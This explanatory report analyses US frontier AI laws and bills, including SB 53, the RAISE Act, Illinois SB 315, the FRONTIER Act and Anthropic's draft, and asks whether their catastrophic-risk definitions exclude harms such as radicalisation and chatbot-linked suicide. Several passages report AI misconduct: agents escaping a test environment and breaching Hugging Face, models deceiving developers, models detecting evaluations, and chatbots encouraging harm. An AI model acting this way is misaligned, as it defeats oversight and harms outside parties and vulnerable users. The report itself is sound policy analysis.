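# Frontier AI laws aimed at catastrophe and the societal harms they leave out

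## How frontier AI laws work and which harms are in dispute

Frontier AI laws put duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models because of what those models can do. Since 2025, American legislators have defined the danger in these laws as catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or billion-dollar losses from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Critics say this definition leaves out harms that affect people one at a time, such as radicalisation and mental health crises linked to chatbots. Defenders reply that other laws should cover those harms.

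### The American laws so far

The first American attempt at a frontier AI law failed in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom then set up a working group whose recommendations guided Wiener's next bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. He signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

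New York came next with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was tougher than California's law because it would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to the California text, and the negotiated version dropped that ban. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm Wiley, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

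Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It too takes effect in January 2027, but its heaviest duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models in those states as everywhere else.

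Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a wide discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. On 23 July 2026 they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which in that form would displace much of what the states have done. Democrats then won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. According to her 19 November summary, the revised bill would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast published *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). What follows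 describes the bill as introduced.

### Which models and companies the laws cover

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The statute's text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so splitting the work into stages does not keep a model under the threshold. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while a hundred thousand such chips running at full efficiency would need about twelve days.

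Legislators care about what a model can do, but nobody knows that for certain before the model exists, so the laws use the number of operations in training as a test. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, and the criteria for that review amount to a rationale for this test. The test should be simple, a developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover it, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Compute meets these criteria fairly well because companies plan their computing budgets in advance and outsiders can at least estimate the total from the hardware and how long it ran.

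Compute is still a proxy, and it may become less reliable as better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to consider efficiency gains when revising the thresholds, but would only allow the official to raise them, even though such gains are, if anything, a reason to lower them.

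SB 53 also classifies developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The stated aim was to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about its new models, report serious incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large ones have the more demanding duties. New York's original test paired 10^26 operations with $100 million in compute costs, but the final version of its law adopted California's test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

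A revenue test alone can miss an AI company that spends enormous sums before it earns much, so the FRONTIER Act would also consider spending. It would define a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" tier would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A laboratory that had earned $60 million and spent $2 billion in three years would fall outside California's definition of a large developer but meet the FRONTIER Act's. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a separate federal bill, sets its thresholds at more than $100 million in training compute and at least $500 million earned from the system itself in the prior year.

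The compute threshold does not depend on who uses a model or what for, so a companion chatbot built on a model below 10^26 operations is outside these laws however many people talk to it. Companion chatbots are those designed or used for a sustained, human-like relationship with the user.

### What developers have to do

Nearly all the duties in these laws depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident causes more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in property damage, in one of a few listed ways. The laws do not require developers to plan for or assess harms outside that definition, and mostly do not require them to report such harms.

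The central duty is to publish a safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. SB 53 requires large developers to cover ten topics, including the thresholds they use to decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, the mitigations they apply, how their risk assessments affect the decision to release a model, and how they protect its weights, the numerical parameters needed to copy it. The framework must also cover models they use only in-house. Developers must review it every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

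Under California's SB 53, each company sets its own thresholds and writes its own rules, which the law then requires it to follow. Several large developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to make those promises publicly accountable, so that they can be monitored and enforced. New York's wording is a little more demanding. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California asks how they approach it. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

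A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model. Smaller frontier developers need only give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Both state laws accept a system card, the technical document many companies already issue with a new model, if it contains the required information.

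Developers must report critical safety incidents. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, theft of or tampering with model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In California and New York, theft and loss of control count only if at least one person dies or suffers bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, drops that condition. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, while New York and the FRONTIER Act give them 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

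Audits are the newest duty, and there are two kinds. A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. An adequacy assessment checks whether the framework is good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly compliance audit of every large developer. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess the adequacy of their safeguards, with a report at least every six months. The assessor would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves considerable room for judgement. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's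 development or use.

Whistleblower protection serves a similar purpose, since employees may know of a danger before an auditor does. California protects staff who report dangers to public health or safety from catastrophic risk, or violations of the act, to regulators or their employer. Illinois adds confidential reporting channels. The table's revenue figure for Illinois comes from the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

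| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | Revenue over $500 million a year | Same as California | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, plus adequacy assessments for the very largest |
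| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Public authorities enforce frontier AI laws. Under New York's RAISE Act, for instance, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Violations include a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. The act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

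### The harms in dispute

Societal harm means harm spread over many people or over public life, as opposed to one mass-casualty event. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act do not define the term, and its boundaries are unclear. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Congress. Much of what he would leave to the states could count as societal harm. The argument over frontier laws centres on two narrower kinds.

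Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to accept or support violence for a cause. A person can be radicalised without ever attacking anyone. Psychological destabilisation is the onset or worsening of delusion, mania, suicidal thinking or harmful dependence in connection with chatbot use. This definition should leave the cause open, because a chatbot may push a stable person into crisis, or a person already in crisis may turn to a chatbot.

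People who argue about these harms often conflate three things that can vary separately: how severe the harm is for each person, how many people it affects, and whether it happens in a single event or builds up over time. Suppose that sixty people took their own lives over two years, each after months of conversation with the same chatbot. The harm to each would be as severe as in a terrorist attack, and more than fifty people would have died, but there would be no single event. A slight increase in loneliness among a hundred million users would affect far more people, but each of them only mildly. Radicalisation can involve both gradual change and a single event, because a person may change slowly and then commit a massacre.

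The distinction affects the duties above. A 72-hour deadline works only if the developer can identify when something happened, and a dependence that deepens over a year has no such moment. Coverage tests raise the same difficulty. Fiefia's own frontier bill, HB 286, which died in the Utah Senate in 2026, used different tests for different duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Developers above its compute and revenue thresholds would have had to publish a public safety plan. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach, so that duty depended on the chatbot's audience as well.

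Most states have kept catastrophic risk and societal harms in separate bills. When SB 53 passed, the law firm ZwillGen (2025) already saw some bills aimed at frontier models and others at companion chatbots or mental health treatment. The parties disagree about whether this split is a sensible division of labour or a gap. Defenders of the present laws would confine frontier laws to catastrophic risk and deal with other harms in statutes written for those harms. Critics would extend frontier developers' duties to societal harms. A third camp would leave societal harms mainly to the courts, under general law such as product liability and consumer protection.

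## What the definitions of catastrophic risk cover and exclude

The federal FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as the laws that California, New York and Illinois have already enacted. Under its definition, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must exceed a numerical threshold, result from a single incident, and occur in one of the ways the definition lists. A very serious harm can therefore fall outside the law if just one of these four elements is missing.

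### The four elements in the FRONTIER Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the first element is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm. Developers therefore have to plan for attacks that nobody has yet attempted. The model need not be the only cause of the harm, or even the main one. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a stricter causal test, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in it, but the final version has neither phrase, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

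The second element is the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses. Deaths and injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. The bill does not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether a severe psychiatric illness counts. It arguably does, because the drafters wrote "serious physical injury" in the rule on urgent reports but left out "physical" here. But a court might decide that the injury has to be physical, because the definition lists it next to death and is about weapons and violent crime.

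Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data can count as well as destroyed buildings. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. Lost sales, lost wages and the cost of cleaning up after an attack are harder to classify, because they are economic losses but not obviously losses of property.

All of this harm must arise from a single incident, another term the bill leaves undefined. The deaths can happen over time. If someone released a pathogen that killed people over six months, all the deaths would arise from one release. But the requirement rules out adding up harms that have separate origins.

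The last element is the route. The incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- giving help that is not publicly available with the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- acting with no meaningful human oversight or intervention, in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
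- evading the control of its developer or a user.

Guns and ordinary explosives are not on the list of weapons, so a model that helped someone plan a mass shooting would not qualify under the first route, however detailed its advice. The list of crimes is also short. It includes theft by false pretences, which covers much fraud, but not manslaughter or encouraging a suicide. No route mentions persuasion. Radicalisation and psychological destabilisation mostly fall outside the definition, mainly because a model can change what a person believes or wants without supplying a weapon, committing a listed crime or escaping anyone's control.

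### The exclusions and the benefit test

The FRONTIER Act also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information already available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion would cover instructions printed in a textbook but not instructions available only from rival chatbots. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

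The exclusion for public information would probably not protect a developer whose chatbot had radicalised someone. Extremist manifestos are easy to find, but months of conversation adapted to one person's grievances are not available elsewhere in similar form. The list of routes would give the developer a much better defence.

When weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, assessors of very large developers would have to consider the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a one in 100,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills a million people, which amounts to ten expected deaths a year. If the assessor expected medical research with the model to save a hundred lives a year, the model could pass the assessment by this calculation. The bill does not specify whether assessors should multiply probability by size or give extra weight to the worst outcomes,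 or set a common unit for comparing lives with, say, economic growth.

The comparison also weighs any anticipated benefit, including companionship or emotional support, against only catastrophic risk. If a model comforted many lonely people and drove some others to suicide, the assessor could count the comfort but would have no obvious place to count the suicides. An assessor might deduct them by treating "anticipated benefits" as net benefits, but the bill does not require this.

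### How the other laws and bills compare

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which Newsom vetoed that year, was broader in several ways. It used the term "critical harm" and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, summarised its financial test as $500 million in damage from related incidents. The bill as passed does not contain the phrase "related incidents", but it covers a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, which has much the same effect for those attacks. Its other provisions do not limit the number of incidents.

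SB 1047 also covered a much longer list of crimes. A model acting with limited human oversight could cause critical harm through conduct that, if a person did it, would be a crime under California's Penal Code requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or would be soliciting or aiding such a crime. A final clause covered other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity, which would have extended the law to dangers its drafters had not thought of but left developers less sure what to test for.

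California's next attempt, SB 53, has the narrower definition that other legislators have since copied. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the final text, lists the exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and lost share value among the concessions that the bill's supporters made to its opponents. New York's definition is identical, according to Gluck. The Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's wording almost exactly but omits the sentence on share value. Davis Wright Tremaine confirm that the enacted Illinois law closely follows the other two states' definitions.

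| Law or bill | Harm threshold | Single incident required | Help with weapons | Autonomous conduct | Separate route for evading control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", undefined, or for some routes $500 million in damage | No | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; precise instructions for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; a wide range of crimes, including soliciting or aiding them | No |
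| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss | Yes | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Yes | Same as California | Same as California | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Yes | Same as California | Same as California | Yes |
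| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Same as California | Yes | Non-public help with the same weapons or cyber weapons | Same as California | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft, as reported | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damages | Not reported | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Yes |

The difference over cyber weapons matters if a criminal gang uses a frontier model to write malicious code and then directs the attack itself. California's law does not cover this, because cyber weapons are not on its list and the gang is overseeing the attack. The FRONTIER Act would cover it if the model's help was not publicly available and the other elements were present. The federal bill also drops the requirement that the help be "expert-level", so fairly basic assistance could count.

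Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill called the AEGIS Act. Its text is not public, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described it on 5 November as an early, private draft. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's reporting, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold in the table. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. This list leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as murder, assault, extortion and theft by an autonomous model.

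The three reported routes limit the government's power to stop a model, but the developer's other duties may cover slightly more. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework. Under that framework (Anthropic, 2026), developers would test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make any of these worse. The company chose these risks because it considers them severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and it expects the list to change. It also recommends a general definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's. If the draft bill follows that advice, it would include the single-incident requirement. The framework would apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, so it would reach less powerful models than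 the state laws do. But it would cover only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. The draft is certainly weaker on emergency powers, since the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before a model could be suspended. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by order, for 45 days on a preliminary determination and 90 days on a final one, and the developer could challenge the order afterwards, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act also defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely, as a "present or impending" one. Taken literally, that could include any catastrophic risk that exists today, even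 if the disaster is years away.

In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, is working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican. Semafor reported in September 2026 that the senators had not released the text, though Cruz had described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were considering a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This duty would require developers to do more than publish a framework, but if it covers only the threats Cruz named, it would apply to fewer dangers than the state laws.

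### Five invented cases

The cases below are invented, and each assumes a frontier model from a developer that the laws cover. The table applies the FRONTIER Act's definition to the harm that occurred in each case.

| Case | Numerical threshold | Single incident | Listed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker kills eight people after months of encouragement from a chatbot | Not met | Met | Probably not met |
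| One attacker kills sixty people after the same encouragement | Met | Met | Probably not met |
| 200 people take their own lives separately after talking to the same model | Met only if the deaths are added together | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| An autonomous cyberattack costs $400 million | Not met | Met | Met |
| An autonomous cyberattack costs $1.2 billion | Met if enough of the cost is property loss | Met | Met |

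In the first case, eight deaths are too few to meet the definition unless the attacker also seriously injured at least 43 other people. But the definition is about risk, so the number of victims in one attack does not determine what the developer must plan for. A chatbot that can talk one person into killing eight people could foreseeably talk another into killing sixty. Whether the developer's safety framework must address that danger depends on the route to the harm, as in the second case.

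The best argument that the second case meets a listed route relies on accomplice law. In most American states, a person who intentionally encourages a murderer can also be guilty of murder. If a human friend had spent months urging the attacker on, a prosecutor might charge that friend with murder, so the chatbot's conduct "would constitute" murder if an individual had committed it. Nobody at the company was reading the conversations, so there was arguably no meaningful human oversight.

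This argument has several problems. An accomplice must intend the crime, and it is unclear what it would mean for a chatbot to do so. The attacker took part in every conversation and could have ended it, which a court might regard as meaningful human intervention. The history of the wording also counts against the argument. SB 1047 expressly mentioned soliciting and aiding crimes, while SB 53, which the same senator wrote a year later, mentions neither, and the FRONTIER Act follows SB 53. A developer would probably win this dispute, although the wording is loose enough for a regulator to try the argument. The result would be different if the chatbot had given the attacker non-public help with making a nerve agent, because the definition lists that separately.

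There are two obstacles to bringing the 200 suicides under the definition. Each death has its own time, place and history of conversations, so the deaths are most naturally read as 200 incidents. A lawyer for the families might reply that they all arose from one faulty update, which the company released to every user on the same day. This is the better argument if the model was safe before the update and dangerous afterwards. But the incident has to involve the model doing one of the listed things. The developer released the update, and the model's part took place in 200 separate sets of conversations.

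Even if a court accepted the faulty update as a single incident, there would still be no obvious route for these deaths to meet the definition. Encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, but a different crime from murder. To include these deaths, legislators would therefore have to add a route that covered them as well as delete the words "single incident".

SB 1047 might have covered both the sixty killings and the suicides. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident, it applied even if a model had limited human oversight, and its list of crimes was broad enough to include encouraging a suicide. The problem of a chatbot's intent would have remained, and a court would have had to decide whether 200 deaths in different places were "mass casualties", a term the bill did not define. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court will answer these questions, but its text shows that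 a law aimed at catastrophe can be broader than the present ones.

The cyberattacks fit much more easily, because the definition lists them. A single $400 million attack is still too small to qualify under the current texts, which require $1 billion in damage, or under SB 1047, which required $500 million, unless it also seriously injures more than 50 people, for instance by shutting down hospitals. Three such attacks by the same model in a week would total $1.2 billion, but they might not count as one incident if they were separate break-ins rather than a single piece of self-spreading code that hit three companies. SB 1047 would have counted separate break-ins together as a series if the targets were critical infrastructure.

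In the $1.2 billion case, the dispute would be over which losses count as property. If $700 million of the cost was destroyed data and equipment and $500 million was lost sales, the attack would fall $300 million short of the threshold unless lost sales counted. The amount of human involvement could also matter. If an operator approved each target, the attack would no longer be autonomous, and the state laws probably wouldn't cover it at all. The FRONTIER Act might still cover it as non-public help with a cyber weapon.

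No known event comes close to these numbers. Baker Botts noted in November 2026 that the incidents recently disclosed by leading AI companies had not caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

### What developers must report without mass harm

The duty to report critical safety incidents can apply to much smaller events. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report stolen weights even if no one was injured, including when an employee copied them without permission. Such reports give the authorities early warning, since a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards and may not use it to hurt anyone until months later.

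California and New York have largely given up early warning of incidents by requiring a death or injury before a report is due, and Illinois has the same condition. The report may therefore come after the harm that a warning could have prevented. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this limit among the concessions to SB 53's opponents. Anthropic's framework would require reports of stolen weights whether or not anyone was hurt, but would keep the injury condition for loss of control.

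The injury condition affects whether the $400 million cyberattack must be reported. If the model escaped its developer's control and attacked a company on its own, the developer would have to report the loss of control under the FRONTIER Act. In the three states it would not have to, as long as nobody was physically hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. If a criminal told the model to attack and then left it to work alone, even the FRONTIER Act might not require a report, because the model was doing what its user wanted and there might be no loss of control.

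Deception is the only trigger that, in every current text, applies before any harm occurs. It counts only if it undermines the developer's own controls or monitoring and happens outside a test designed to provoke it, so deceiving a vulnerable user for months would not count.

The remaining trigger is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but its wording is unclear when the harm falls below the threshold. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's help to make a pathogen that could kill more than fifty people, and its release kills twelve. A regulator could say that the risk came about and caused twelve deaths, while the developer could say that a catastrophic risk comes about only once the harm passes the threshold.

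None of the state laws, nor the FRONTIER Act, has a trigger specifically for suicides, psychotic episodes or extremist violence. The closest is loss of control causing death or bodily injury. The laws do not define loss of control, but its more natural meaning is that the people responsible can no longer direct or stop a model. Suppose a company trains its chatbot never to encourage suicide, the chatbot does so anyway, and the user dies. The chatbot is still running on the company's servers, and the company can correct it or switch it off. A wider reading, in which the company lost control because the chatbot broke a rule, is possible, but it would turn almost any dangerous malfunction that injured someone into a reportable loss of control.

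The 24-hour deadline for urgent reports applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. A developer that learned from its logs that a user was about to take their own life, or to attack a school, would have no duty to report it under these provisions.

One federal bill includes some societal harms in its definition of a reportable incident. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and collect data on "adverse AI incidents", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. These include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labour markets. Erosion of this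 kind can build up gradually across a society without any single incident or any deaths. The list does not mention mental health or radicalisation.

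## The case for confining frontier laws to catastrophic risk

Most people who want to confine frontier laws to catastrophic risk accept that chatbots can also harm individual users, but they want other laws to address those harms. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lori Trahan about the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. She called its scope "deliberately narrow". It covers the development of frontier models, where she thinks catastrophic risks originate, and leaves products and their use to the states. She wanted state law to continue to apply to companion apps that harm minors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly leaves child safety and consumer protection to the states. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the House Energy and Commerce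 Committee also already had a separate package of bills on children's safety.

Five arguments support this position. Some of them are good reasons to have rules on catastrophe but weaker reasons to leave other harms out.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Governments usually learn to regulate a product from its accidents, but that is too late if the first accident is a pandemic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, warns that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but by the time the evidence is firm it may be too late to prevent the harm. The report therefore counts sound prediction as evidence, along with observed damage, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear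 weapon explode to know what it would do. Even in his veto message, Newsom agreed with Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, a passage quoted in the July analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

The evidence of harm is weaker for catastrophic risks than for some other risks. Bommasani and colleagues list scams, child sexual abuse material, bias and privacy violations among the risks with clear evidence of harm. They put AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in a second group, where the evidence was unclear but growing. Some experts expected large-scale harm from these risks within months, and others not for decades. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, which supports concern about biological attacks, but Bommasani and colleagues caution that exam-style scores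 can be a poor guide to what a model does in use.

So the argument depends on how much harm waiting would allow. Suppose an update to a chatbot starts pushing some users towards suicide. Each death is irreversible, but the company can withdraw the update after the first reports, and legislators can write a rule before many more people die. Nobody can withdraw a pathogen that is already spreading, and this difference justifies acting on weaker evidence in the case of the pathogen.

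It doesn't justify ignoring the chatbot, though. Society can correct its mistakes only if somebody notices them, which is a reason to make companies report such deaths. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a system for reporting adverse events so that governments could learn about harms that arise in practice, well beyond catastrophes. They did not endorse any particular bill.

### The agent incidents of 2026

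The evidence for some of the listed routes became much firmer in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Los Angeles Times columnist remarked in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* that a human who did the same could have committed a string of white-collar felonies. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the act, cited the escape as the kind of incident that shouldn't be kept from the public. By October, according to CNA, revelations about agents escaping their developers' control had made security a prominent issue in Washington.

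A developer's own agents can therefore break into an outside system without the developer intending it. Autonomous cyberattacks and the evasion of control are no longer hypothetical. However, the incidents provide no evidence about biological weapons and little about how large an attack could become. Baker Botts noted that none is known to have reached the legal threshold for casualties or damage. The blogger thezvi had already made the same point about Hugging Face in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

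He added that the breach would therefore not have triggered anything under Anthropic's AEGIS draft, although any reasonable person would want it reported. But the same post quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft does require a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. If so, the breach would have been reportable, and the high threshold would matter mainly for the government's power to block a model.

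### Compute as a test

Training compute is a reasonable guide to whether a model can help design a pathogen or find flaws in software, but a poor guide to whether it can harm a lonely person. A small model with a warm persona and memory of earlier conversations might encourage delusions as effectively as a model a hundred times larger. A law about dependence or delusion that applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would miss many of the companies it was meant for. On this view, legislators should write frontier laws for the dangers that grow with scale and regulate companion chatbots by what they do and who uses them.

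Bommasani and colleagues partly support the first half of this argument. They attribute most of the recent progress to scale, with training compute growing about fourfold a year. But they also note that developers now need less compute to reach a given level of performance, and get some of their gains by using more compute when a model runs. If a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^26 training operations today and that requirement halves every year, in two years a developer could reach it with 5 × 10^25, half the legal threshold, and the law would not apply.

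Defenders of narrow laws know that a threshold may miss some powerful models. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged this when it endorsed SB 53, but called the bill's threshold an acceptable starting point.

The second half of the argument shows that compute should not be the only test for societal harms, but not that frontier developers should have no duties concerning them. A company can train an enormous model and also run a chatbot with millions of vulnerable users, and a small rival's exemption is a weak reason to exempt the large company too. Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible threshold, and Doug Fiefia's Utah bill combined such a test with a compute test. Legislators can therefore solve the drafting problem, though the law would be more complicated.

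### Free speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to suppress speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that favour one opinion over another. A regulator can tell a developer to stop its model from helping with a nerve agent without taking sides in a political argument, but telling the developer to prevent radicalisation means deciding which opinions a chatbot may argue for. A chatbot might persuade one user that a war is unjust and another that he should join an armed group. Both users have changed their political beliefs, and a law would have to separate the two cases without punishing dissent.

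Trahan told Hendrix that she would not accept mechanisms "prone to First Amendment challenges". She didn't say which mechanisms she meant, so her remark only indirectly supports confining the law to catastrophe.

A company could also challenge narrow laws as interference with its own speech, including the duty to publish a safety framework and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would have some case, though a weaker one than against a rule on persuasion, because these duties concern facts about a product.

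The argument is also much stronger for radicalisation than for psychological destabilisation. A duty to recognise a suicidal user and direct them to help depends on the user's condition, not their politics. A duty to report deaths to the authorities would not restrict what a chatbot says. Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech at all is a separate question for the courts.

### A list short enough to audit

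Under the discussion draft, licensed auditors would have assessed cybersecurity, biosecurity, loss of control, and "uplift" towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they could find elsewhere. An auditor might estimate it by giving two groups of novices the same laboratory planning task, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and comparing the results. With four topics, an auditor can hire specialists in each and compare companies on the same tests. An auditor told to assess "harm to society" would first have to define it, and different auditors might define it differently.

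A short list of risks makes auditing easier, but the tests for those risks are still immature. Bommasani and colleagues called evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" in 2025. They also reported that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, in which case a test may underestimate the danger. An advocate of independent auditing admits in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the science is nowhere near what serious oversight needs. In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly audits under SB 53 but delayed them until 2030 so that the auditing industry could grow, and the final act does not require audits.

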